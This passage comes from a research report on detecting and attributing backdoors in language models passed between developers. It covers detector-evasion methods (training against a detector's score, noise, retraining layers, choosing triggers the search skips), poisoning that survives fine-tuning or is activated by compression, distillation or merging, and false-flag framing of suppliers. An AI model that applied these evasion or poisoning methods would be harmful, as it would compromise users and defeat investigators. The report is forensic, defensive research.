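The simplest rule scans the earliest layers that have changed. It found 6 of 8 triggers when the attacker left the early layers alone. But if the attacker inserts the backdoor and then retrains the early layers on clean data, those become the earliest changed layers. The rule then scans only harmless changes and misses the backdoor, and in this case it recovered 0 of 10 triggers.

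A stricter rule ignores any layer that has changed much less than it does in clean models. Khilar set the threshold at

$$\theta = 0.8 \, \min_{c} \rho(c)$$

where ρ(*c*) is the size of the change in clean model *c*, relative to the median clean model, and the minimum also covers every scanned part of the network. An attacker can pass this test by adding noise of the right size, which reduced recovery to 0 of 8, or by retraining the early layers for longer. The rule also fails without an attacker. A model trained with small adjustments at each step may fall below the threshold everywhere, so the rule finds nothing to scan, even if the model is clean. Collecting more clean models makes matters worse, because each addition can only leave the minimum where it is or lower it.

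The third rule compares each layer with the suspect's other layers instead of with clean models. Nobody has broken it yet, but the closest attempt came within about 4% of the threshold. Each doubling of the attacker's retraining time raised the measured size by 16% to 39%, so longer retraining would probably break this rule too.

A fixed range avoids the problem because the attacker cannot influence it, but an attacker who knows the range can work outside it. Scanning more layers does not help much. In one model, a scan of three later layers ranked the trigger first, but a scan of all the layers up to that depth and beyond missed it. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models. Clean models' highest scores ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across the scanned parts of the network, so a noisy layer can easily outweigh an informative one.

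Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each score by the highest score a clean model reached in the same place. Recovery of ordinary backdoors then dropped from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The layers that change most during fine-tuning tend to have both the most noise and the clearest trace of the trigger, so the correction removed both.

### Training against the detector

The most damaging attacker in Khilar's tests knew the formula for the method's score and, without avoiding any layers, trained the model to keep that score low for the trigger while still learning the backdoor. This evasion did not change the attack success rate (1.00) or the accuracy on ordinary questions (0.88).

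In all eight models trained this way, the weights still contained a trace of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one part of one layer. The method missed the trigger because it keeps only each token's highest score. If the trigger "ledger" ranks first in one layer with a score of 6, but an unrelated word scores 9 in another, the method returns the unrelated word. The attacker therefore only has to push the trigger's highest score below some other word's highest score, which is easier than erasing the trace everywhere.

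This is roughly what happened for one of the two triggers, which stayed between second and eighth overall. The other dropped to between 161st and 863rd. Khilar suggests that a method could report the top word from each place, giving the investigator about ten candidates to try. But such a list might still miss one trigger, because Khilar's example of a place where it ranked first is outside the range the method normally scans. Nobody has measured how many misleading candidates the list would produce for clean models.

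The sample is also very small. If a method really succeeded with probability *p* on independent models, it would fail on all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 17% for the 16 failures on filled layers but 78% for two failures, so the result at any one strength is weak evidence. Pooling all eight models would lower the figure to 31%, but they involve only two triggers and are not independent. The effect also did not grow steadily as Khilar increased the pressure on the score. Since none of the models had more than 0.5 billion weights, the attacker might have to give up more or less in a model of the size D uses.

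### Evasion when the investigator runs the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that searches for a trigger by running the model. They did not test it against an attacker who trains the model to defeat it, but they describe one who would train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. This could make the scanner's task much harder, because it often succeeds with an approximate trigger.

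In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a context-dependent trigger, which the scanner was not designed to find. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, however the user phrased it. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, and the scanner relies on that memorisation to find candidates.

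Their own method takes a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The investigator then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences across the layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

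Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's activity at layer *l* after reading prompt *x*. High-scoring prompts indicate topics on which the suspect is doing something unusual. A version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity often separated triggers more clearly. Of 518 prompt groups, the one about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts had to contain the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues then let the attacker train the suspect model to keep its activity close to the public model's. In six attempts, the backdoor worked on 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. It also activated on 2% to 13% of prompts that should not have triggered it. The Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place.

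Evading the investigation therefore made the backdoor much less reliable, but it gave the attacker some protection. In the attempt that kept the backdoor working 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st, just outside the top 5%, so an investigator who read only the top 5% would have missed it. The attacker did not know which prompts the investigator would use. Someone able to rehearse the whole procedure might evade it while keeping the backdoor more reliable. The researchers call this test preliminary because it covered one backdoor in one model of about 7 billion weights.

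*SpecGuard* (2026) found that an attacker can make a backdoor somewhat harder to detect without making it less effective. Its detector uses a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model accepts fewer proposals. An attacker who trained the model to hide this change reduced the detector's AUC to 0.819 while keeping an attack success rate of 1.00. Hiding the change more thoroughly made the backdoor unreliable. Even an attacker who trained against the exact draft model did not achieve both a high success rate and a low chance of detection.

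*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that process both images and text. It tested three ways of training a backdoored model to evade a detector that monitors attention, and the detector largely withstood them. According to the paper, this is because the backdoor has to draw the model's attention to the trigger to work. The result is encouraging for Microsoft's scanner, which also relies on unusual attention, but that scanner measures a different pattern in a different kind of model.

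An attacker may also evade detection by choosing a suitable trigger, which requires no control over training. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a method that searches for triggers in a small language model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacker poisoned 2% of the training data and used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for a positive verdict. The backdoor worked every time, but the method failed to detect it because the search ignores words that the model would treat as positive anyway, including both words in this trigger.

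The attack still succeeded, but its trigger became less precise. Other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for a neutral trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words from incoming text could also remove the trigger, though it would reduce ordinary accuracy by 4%. But a less precise trigger helps an attacker who is worried about an investigation. A model that overreacts to "magnificent" looks much like one that learned a crude association from ordinary reviews, so the owner could plausibly claim that nobody had planted a backdoor.

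Lelle found the opposite pattern with adapters. When the trigger was made of common words, only close variants of it activated the backdoor, so a reasonable set of test phrases would have missed it almost entirely. With the same number of poisoned examples, this backdoor's average success rate was 0.79, compared with 1.00 for the one whose trigger mentioned an internet standard. More poisoned examples might close the gap, but Lelle did not test how many it would take.

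### Who pays for evasion

In these tests, when attackers who controlled only the data found an evasion that worked at all, it usually made their attack worse. The backdoor was weaker in Shan and colleagues' experiments and in Lelle's, and the trigger was less specific in the film review test. Attackers who controlled training often avoided this tradeoff. They could hide the trigger completely from Khilar's method and partly from *SpecGuard*'s detector, with no loss of attack success.

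One reason is that a contractor controls only the examples, which must both teach the backdoor and avoid suspicion. Changes that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. Someone who controls training can pursue the goals separately, using poisoned examples to teach the behaviour and an additional training objective to hide the evidence.

Whether evidence survives also depends on whether the backdoor needs it. Khilar's method reads a mark that the backdoor does not need, so an attacker can remove the mark without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues measure how differently the model behaves internally near the trigger, and a backdoor cannot work without some such difference. This would explain why their attacker had to give up a lot to evade detection, despite controlling the training. Investigators should therefore prefer evidence the backdoor depends on, even if a by-product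 is quicker to read.

None of these tests tried the same method against both kinds of attacker, which weakens the comparison. Most of the evidence about attacks through data comes from image classifiers, while most of the evidence about attacks through training comes from small language models. The code-completion results also suggest that a data supplier may sometimes avoid being traced without trying, if the method is unsuitable.

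How much D can learn from a negative result depends on who the suspect is. If B kept its data and CodeTracer finds nothing in it, that is fairly good evidence that B's contractor did not supply files containing the unsafe code. If Khilar's method finds nothing in B's weight difference, D learns very little about B itself, because B could have removed the trace through training. Running a triggered input from D's logs through each version would be more useful than either result. None of the evasions above would stop the backdoored version from responding to the trigger, because the attacker wanted that response.

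### Blind contests

Researchers who attack their own method know what they planted and may not try as hard as an outsider to break it. Contests assign attack and defence to different people. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that the organisers trained the models to resist standard ways of searching for triggers. Khilar cites a recall of about 0.16 for such searches, which the organisers considered comparable to picking sentences at random.

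The trading firm Jane Street held a much larger test in 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and reportedly spent 20,000 GPU hours on the training. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how contestants received the complete weights and could also query the models and record their internal activity. The contest also included a warm-up model with 7 billion weights.

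According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The warm-up may have been easier than intended, because its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi but the model often responded to any mention of pi. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* recounts how one contestant made progress on some of the models by examining their weights after prompts and activity had led nowhere. Weight analysis may therefore still be useful on models of this size, despite its poor record on large models elsewhere.

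The contest also showed that a wrong answer can be convincing. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya accepted an effect only if it held up in repeated runs and in comparison with similar prompts. The proposed trigger for the first model was a prompt that looked like a year, but the real one was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. Without the organisers' sealed answer, such a repeatable effect could have passed for a solution.

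Jane Street's contest does not settle how well investigations withstand evasion. Contestants had to find a trigger without a triggered input to start from, whereas D has a triggered input and must name the developer who planted the backdoor. It is also unclear whether the organisers trained the models to evade any particular detection method.

A more decisive contest would use large models that had passed through several developers, with attackers who had read the published methods. Some attackers could supply only data, while others would control a whole stage of training. The organisers would record each backdoor's success rate with and without the evasion, to show how much the evasion weakened the backdoor. They would also include developer chains with no backdoor, to measure how often investigators accuse someone when nobody is guilty. If investigators examined 59 of these clean chains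 and accused nobody, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true rate of false accusations was below 5%.

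## Is the stage where the behaviour appears the stage where it was inserted?

Running a triggered input from D's logs through every saved version shows where the behaviour first appears. But someone may have planted it at an earlier stage, or even in a different model.

### Backdoors from pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoned web text still affects a model after the clean training that turns it into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One of these, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger, survived even with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make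 models obey harmful requests, did not survive. Souly and colleagues also found that simulated safety training cut a backdoor's success rate almost to zero in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

A backdoor inserted during pretraining may be barely visible until the model is fine-tuned. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and the payload was a command that downloaded and ran an attacker's program. The base models had low attack success rates because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. After the first round of clean fine-tuning, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of triggered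 prompts. The figure was 91.3% after the second clean round and 92.7% after the third. The attack was weaker in smaller models, and a trigger made of rare characters reached only 10.5% in the largest.

When Hu and colleagues gave the same later training to models without poisoned pretraining, those models never produced the command. The clean fine-tuning had only taught the poisoned model a format in which its existing backdoor could work. An investigator who tested the poisoned model's versions in order would still find little wrong with the base model and a serious backdoor in the fine-tuned one. In D's chain, that would wrongly point to B.

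D could also miss such a backdoor by testing each prompt only once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², which reaches 92% when *p* is about 8%.

### Why subtraction can miss an inherited backdoor

Let *W* be the base model that clean pretraining would have produced, and let *b* be the change that the poison made to it. B's fine-tuning then adds Δ_B, and subtracting A's published model gives

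$$(W + b + \Delta_B) - (W + b) = \Delta_B$$

However large *b* is, it cancels out. Khilar's method has the same limitation. If the suspect model and its supposedly clean reference both descend from A's poisoned model, both contain *b*, and the trigger may not stand out because B's data may never have included it.

The two kinds of comparison can therefore give different results. Running the versions would suggest that the backdoor entered with B's fine-tuning, but there would be no sign of the trigger in the weight difference. D should then suspect an inherited backdoor, although B could also have planted one and hidden the trace.

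### Harmless steps that switch a backdoor on

Compression can activate a backdoor too. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a study of image classifiers, reports attack success rates on CIFAR-10 of 9% to 29% in full-precision models and 96% to 100% in the same models compressed to 4 bits. A replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reached over 90% with 8-bit compression.

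In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models that users might compress, prune (by removing less important weights) or merge with another model. The researchers altered four models with up to 8 billion weights to show three kinds of bad behaviour, then applied 13 common methods to each. The altered models misbehaved at most 6% of the time before these steps. Afterwards, the rate exceeded 20% in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and method. In one altered Llama model, the trigger had no effect until the researchers compressed the model into the GGUF format, after which it worked 78% of the time. In a preliminary experiment, harmless fine-tuning could also activate the bad behaviour.

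If B had released such a model, B's release would pass D's test but C's compressed copy would fail. C would look guilty even though C had only compressed the model, as thousands of other volunteers do. D should therefore compress B's release and test it again before drawing any conclusion about C. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that most evaluations of backdoor defences use only full-precision models. It found that one detector still worked on traffic-sign models after 4-bit compression but failed completely on CIFAR-10.

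### Backdoors that pass through a model's outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment, in which Cloud's team told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student sometimes became fond of cats too.

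A backdoor can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text. The researchers also transferred the backdoor through text alone, using a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million sequences.

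If B had used such a teacher, the backdoor would first appear in B's release, and B's weight difference might well contain traces of it. But searching B's examples for insecure code would find nothing, because the examples would look harmless, so D would need a record of which model wrote them.

A teacher that shares the student's base model is the most likely source. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how often a student's preference for an animal rose above that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model. It happened in 19% of runs when they were Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, and in 14% when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. In those runs, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points for identical models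 and 2.5 points or less for the other two groups. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model. D should therefore start with any teacher that also descends from A's model, but not rule out others.

### Contributions that seem harmless alone

Several people can also contribute to one backdoor. In a well-known attack on federated learning, each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger, and the shared model responds to the whole. In *SoK*, a review with 875 training runs of its own, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured how well single pieces work in image classifiers with patches as triggers. In a typical model trained on pieces, the best single piece was 86% as effective as the full trigger, and no model needed all the pieces. An investigator could test one patch at a time and look for the clients who had trained on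 it.

Harmful behaviour can appear when language models are merged even though the changes that cause it were made earlier. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that merging them would undo their safety training. The merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unaltered originals. Not every altered model seemed harmless on its own. One gave harmful answers to 26.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1% before it was altered. The merged models needed no trigger, so this was a general loss of safety and not strictly a backdoor.

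Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the example answers used in fine-tuning, and then the human preferences used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. When only one of the two was poisoned, the finished models almost never obeyed harmful requests containing the trigger. The larger models often did when both were poisoned, but the smallest resisted. The backdoor from the poisoned example answers had worked well after fine-tuning, but clean reinforcement learning had made it inactive without removing it.

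Both stages used the same trigger. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, as two strangers probably would, each trigger had at most a slight effect, although the researchers also used less poison. If D found a backdoor that needed poison at two stages, D would have some reason to suspect one attacker, or two working together.

### Would it have happened without this step?

These cases raise the question of what it means for a stage to be responsible. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without a given step. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply it to training. They define the effect of a stage *S* as

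$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta) - \gamma(x, \theta_{\text{without } S})$$

where θ is the finished model's weights and γ measures the behaviour of interest on an input *x*. A stage is a but-for cause of the payload if the payload disappears when that stage alone is taken away.

The answer depends on what the stage is compared with. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, skipping the clean fine-tuning would leave a base model that seldom responds to the trigger, so the fine-tuning is a but-for cause of the behaviour. If a different clean round replaced it, the backdoor would probably still appear, so B's choice of data probably made no difference. D should use the second comparison to find out whether B's data was poisoned.

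Suppose B plants a backdoor that works only after compression, and C, unaware of the backdoor, compresses the model. B's alternative is to fine-tune on clean data, and C's is to leave the model uncompressed.

| B plants it | C compresses | Payload appears |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows what happened. Changing either party's action alone gives a row without the payload, so the test identifies both B and C.

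In a second case, B's contractor and the adapter's maker have never met, but each plants the same backdoor, and either contribution is enough.

| Contractor plants it | Adapter's maker plants it | Payload appears |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the case in the last row, changing either action alone leaves the payload in place, so the test identifies neither party, although both are guilty. Rose and colleagues found this flaw in tracing by forgetting.

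Chockler and Halpern (2004), whom Zhang, Du and colleagues cite, propose a way around this. They count the fewest other steps that would have to change before the step in question made a difference. If that number is *k*, the step's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*). In the first case *k* is 0, so B and C each score 1. In the second, the contractor's action makes a difference only if the adapter's maker is removed, so *k* is 1 and each scores ½.

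### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides a fixed total among the steps. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the payload appears when only the steps in *S* happen as they did, and 0 otherwise. Add the *n* steps one at a time, credit each with the change it makes, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

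Here *P*ᵢ is the set of steps added before step *i*. The orders are hypothetical and don't depend on when the steps took place. With two steps there are two orders, and each cell below lists the first party's credit, then the second's.

| Order of adding | Both steps needed | Either step enough |
|---|---|---|
| First party, then second | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second party, then first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
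| Average | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The shares are equal in both cases, but the parties' conduct differs greatly. In the first case, B is an attacker and C did a routine job with no reason to suspect the file. In the second, both parties are attackers, and neither can excuse itself by pointing out that the other would have caused the harm anyway. The Shapley value measures what each step changed, not what anyone knew or intended.

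Dividing a backdoor's success rate between training stages can give absurd results as a measure of blame. In the results of Hu and colleagues, if the base model's low success rate counts as zero, the 92% after fine-tuning divides into 46 percentage points for the poisoned pretraining and 46 for the clean fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data is instead compared with other clean data that activates the backdoor equally well, the fine-tuning's share falls to zero.

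The shares also depend on how D counts the steps. Suppose the payload works only if B plants it and C merges and compresses the model. If D counts C's work as one step, B and C get half each, but if D counts it as two, each step gets a third and C's total rises to two thirds, although nobody acted differently.

### Telling the cases apart

D can distinguish many of these cases by combining saved versions with a few experiments. It can replay B's stage by fine-tuning A's model on clean coding examples and repeat C's compression on B's release. The table gives the expected response to the trigger if only one party planted the backdoor.

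| What happened | A's model | A's model after clean fine-tuning | B's release | B's release, compressed by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining planted it, fine-tuning activates it | Weak or none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B planted it in working form | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| B planted it, compression activates it | No | No | No | Yes |
| The adapter's maker planted it | No | No | No | No |

D should also repeat each apparently harmless step on a clean model. If a trusted model still ignores the trigger after compression with C's settings, compression alone is not the cause. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control when they tested whether a tendency to cheat at chess could pass from one model to another through number sequences. Students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students of an unaltered teacher or of randomly altered teachers.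 The cheating therefore came from the cheating teacher, not from training on number sequences in general.

If two parties planted the same backdoor, D would see B's release respond to the trigger and might stop testing. To find the second insertion, D would have to merge the adapter into a clean fine-tuned model and test the result.

Replaying pretraining is far too expensive for D, but Zhang, Du and colleagues offer a way to estimate a stage's effect from a detailed training log without retraining. Their estimates correlated at about 0.95 with the results of real retraining on handwritten digits, but at only 0.55 to 0.84 on photographs of faces. Their proven upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. The method was also worse at identifying poison spread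 throughout training. Because it adds up the estimated effects of single steps, it could miss poison in two places when either alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

D can therefore test A by fine-tuning A's published model on clean data. If the backdoor appears, that is strong evidence that it was inserted during pretraining, provided that the data is clean and a trusted base model does not show the same behaviour after the same fine-tuning. If it does not appear, the evidence is weaker, because clean training can suppress a backdoor. In one experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, a round of clean training suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that later poisoning could not revive it. D should follow B's training methods as closely as possible and try several versions before it clears A.

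## Can a technical finding support an accusation against a named party?

Suppose D's tests point to B's fine-tuning, and B uses CodeTracer to list the training files that introduced the backdoor. Before B dismisses a contractor or names a suspect to D, it needs to know how often such lists are wrong.

### How many flagged files are innocent

In one test by Gao and colleagues, the training set contained 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer flagged nearly all the poisoned files, but also 40 clean ones. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places, but only about one in three flagged files was poisoned.

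If π is the share of files that are poisoned, *r* the recall and *f* the share of clean files that the method flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here π is 0.025%, *r* is 99% and *f* is 0.05%, so precision is 33%. Poisoned files are so rare that, even with an almost perfect hit rate, a tiny error rate on clean files produces more false flags than correct ones. The chance that a flagged file is clean is therefore 67%. Reading *f* as that chance is an easy mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

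Shan and colleagues' method had a precision of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 with the yellow square, where 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. About 25 of the nearly 5,000 images it flagged were clean, which is also about 0.05% of the 45,000 clean images. The two methods therefore wrongly flagged clean data at almost the same rate, and their precision differed because the amount of poison differed.

| Test | Poisoned items | Found | Clean items flagged | Precision |
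|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics, yellow square on CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 4,945 | 25 | 99.5% |
| CodeTracer, unsafe templates, undisguised | 20 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| CodeTracer, unchecked certificates, encoded library name | 20 | 20 | 72 | 22% |
| CodeTracer, exposed service, seven variants of each file | 140 | 137 | 28 | 83% |
| Poison Forensics, unsafe templates, undisguised | 20 | 7 | 163 | 4% |

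A rounded false positive rate can hide more wrongly flagged files as the training set grows. Gao and colleagues again report a rate of 0.00 for their test with 8 million clean files, this time without a count. If the shortlist still had 500 places, CodeTracer could have flagged as many as 480 clean files without changing that figure, so its precision could have been anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%.

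### From files to people

A flagged developer can be less likely to be guilty than a flagged file is to be poisoned. Gao and colleagues drew their clean files at random from about a million Python files in popular GitHub projects, so the 40 clean files that were flagged probably had close to 40 different authors. If one attacker had supplied all 20 poisoned files, a list of everyone with a flagged file would include about 41 people, only one of them guilty.

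Counting the flagged files for each person helps a great deal. Suppose B has 100 contractors who each delivered about 800 files, and one of them supplied all the poison. The 40 mistakes then average 0.4 per contractor. If they fall at random, the chance that an innocent contractor has at least *m* flagged files is

$$P(m) = 1 - e^{-0.4} \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{0.4^j}{j!}$$

| Flagged files required | Innocent contractors expected to qualify, out of 99 |
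|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.006 |

The guilty contractor has about 20 flagged files, well above every threshold. An attacker who spread the poisoned files across ten accounts would have only two in each and would fall below the stricter thresholds.

The mistakes are unlikely to be spread at random, though, because a programmer who writes an unsafe call once will often write it again. Someone who pasted one bad function into ten files could pass the five-file threshold, even though those ten matches amount to little more than one finding.

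B would learn more from a test that fails for different reasons. In terms of odds, each independent test multiplies what B believed before:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \frac{r_1}{f_1} \times \frac{r_2}{f_2}$$

A file picked at random from Gao and colleagues' training set has odds of 1 to 4,000 of being poisoned. A match from CodeTracer multiplies those odds by about 2,000, raising them to 1 to 2. A second test that flagged 90% of guilty files and 1% of innocent ones would raise them to about 45 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if the second test always made the same mistakes as the first, the odds would stay at 1 to 2. If a contractor had many flagged files, B could retrain the model without them and see whether the backdoor weakens, which tests for cause instead of resemblance.

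Even methods that score people directly, such as the one by Rose and colleagues, are more likely to accuse an innocent person when there are many suspects. Suppose such a method wrongly accuses each innocent data owner 0.1% of the time. If the errors were independent, roughly 1% of investigations with ten owners would accuse someone wrongly, rising to about 63% with 1,000 owners.

### False flags

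The errors discussed so far have been honest, but someone could also plant evidence, called a false flag, to make the investigation blame an innocent party. The simplest false flag is a dishonest report. Suppose a rival knows that one of the contractor's files contains a careless template call. The rival sends B a prompt and an insecure completion that imitates the file, and claims that B's model wrote the completion. CodeTracer never runs the model, so it would match the completion to the contractor's file even if the model had never produced it.

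Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. B can guard against the crudest version by running the prompt through its model and checking D's logs for the exchange. A more skilful attacker would look for an input that actually makes the model write the chosen code. Shan and colleagues describe a similar attack on their own method, in which a crafted input produces an error that the method attributes to an innocent supplier. They expect the attacker to need access to the training data and to face a harder optimisation problem than usual, but they left the attack for later work.

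Both papers recommend that a person review the result, but how much this helps depends on what the reviewer checks. In the example above, the contractor's file does contain unsafe code, so a reviewer who only read the file would probably uphold the accusation. The reviewer also needs to establish where the report came from and whether the file affects the model's behaviour.

Another possible error is blaming one attacker for another's backdoor. Gao and colleagues mixed four attacks into one training set and used CodeTracer to trace a completion caused by only one of them. It missed at most 2% of the responsible files, and the false positive rate was again 0.00. But if each attack had the usual 20 files, CodeTracer could have wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks, and the rate would still have rounded to 0.00. The published figures therefore cannot show whether CodeTracer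 told the attackers apart.

Later experiments have shown that people can manipulate attribution scores, although mostly to gain credit. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied suppliers whose pay depends on how much their data influenced a model. One attack exploits the tendency of unusual examples to look influential and raised the attacker's pay by 185% to 643%. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that a participant in joint training can steer the scores without reducing the model's accuracy. Attackers can raise their own scores more easily than an innocent person's because they control their own data.

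Whoever calculates the influence scores has more freedom to manipulate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes how that person can train a substitute model that is as accurate as the original but gives chosen training examples the desired influence. If B investigated itself, it could use such a model to shift suspicion onto a contractor. D should therefore insist that an outsider run the trace, on a model whose hash matches that of the model B released.

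False claims about whole models raise the same problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a defence against a developer who registers a deceptive fingerprint with a trusted third party, then uses it to claim that an independent developer's model is a stolen copy. The registration is genuine and validly dated, but the fingerprint also matches models the developer had nothing to do with. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses someone who falsely claims to have made another model's parent. Its defence assumes that the hosting platform keeps the parent's files, so the claimant cannot alter them. The claimant there wants undeserved credit, but C could tell the same kind of lie to shift blame for a backdoor to B.

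None of these attacks directly tests whether a supplier can be framed for a backdoor. Designers of other tracing systems have treated protection against framing as a basic requirement for much longer. *Lime* (2014), a system for identifying who leaked a document, requires that a sender be unable to frame a recipient, because otherwise any guilty recipient could claim to have been framed. *Lime* excludes data derived from the original by statistical operations, because too much information may be lost. A trained model is such data, so the guarantee would not apply to it.

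### XZ Utils: a known account and an unknown person

Even a correct trace identifies only the data. B still has to link the data to an account, link the account to a person, and show what that person intended. A case involving a backdoor in ordinary software shows how much investigators can establish from good records.

XZ Utils is a compression tool on nearly every Linux system. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would have let anyone holding a secret key run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated because logging in to a test machine took half a second too long, and he published his findings on 29 March.

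Investigators could then read years of public history. According to btw.media's timeline, the Jia Tan account sent its first patch in October 2021, could change the code directly by December 2022, and made its first release in March 2023. On 23 February 2024 it added the hidden payload, disguised as test files, and a release followed the next day. The script that activated the payload appeared only in the release archives, which carried the account's valid signatures. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, later reviewed the history and found no sign that anyone had forged changes in another person's name.

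The records identified the account but not its owner. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, calls Jia Tan "likely a fictitious identity". Other accounts had pressed Collin to share control of the project, and btw.media considers it a supported inference, but not a confirmed fact, that the same people ran them. Some developers tried to infer Jia Tan's time zone from the account's working hours, but anyone can change a computer's clock. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) quotes a message that calls finding enough evidence to make an attribution stick "a big 'if'". The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation fitted a group believed to work for Russian foreign intelligence, but similar methods are weak evidence of identity.

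More than two years later, nobody has publicly established who was behind the account. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) argues that nobody may ever find out.

Suspicion also fell briefly on Collin, who was innocent. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. The suspension was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew who was involved, but a public accusation would have been much harder to reverse.

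The gaps in D's case are likely to be in different places.

| What investigators must establish | XZ Utils | D's coding assistant, if B's contractors signed their deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Data or code | The payload and the script that activated it | A list of files, many of them possibly innocent |
| Account | Jia Tan's | The contractor's |
| Person | Unknown | Named in the contract, unless someone stole the key |
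| Intent | Clear from the concealment | Often unclear |

If the evidence pointed to the maker of C's adapter, D might have only a Hugging Face username and be no better off than the XZ investigators.

### Accident and intent

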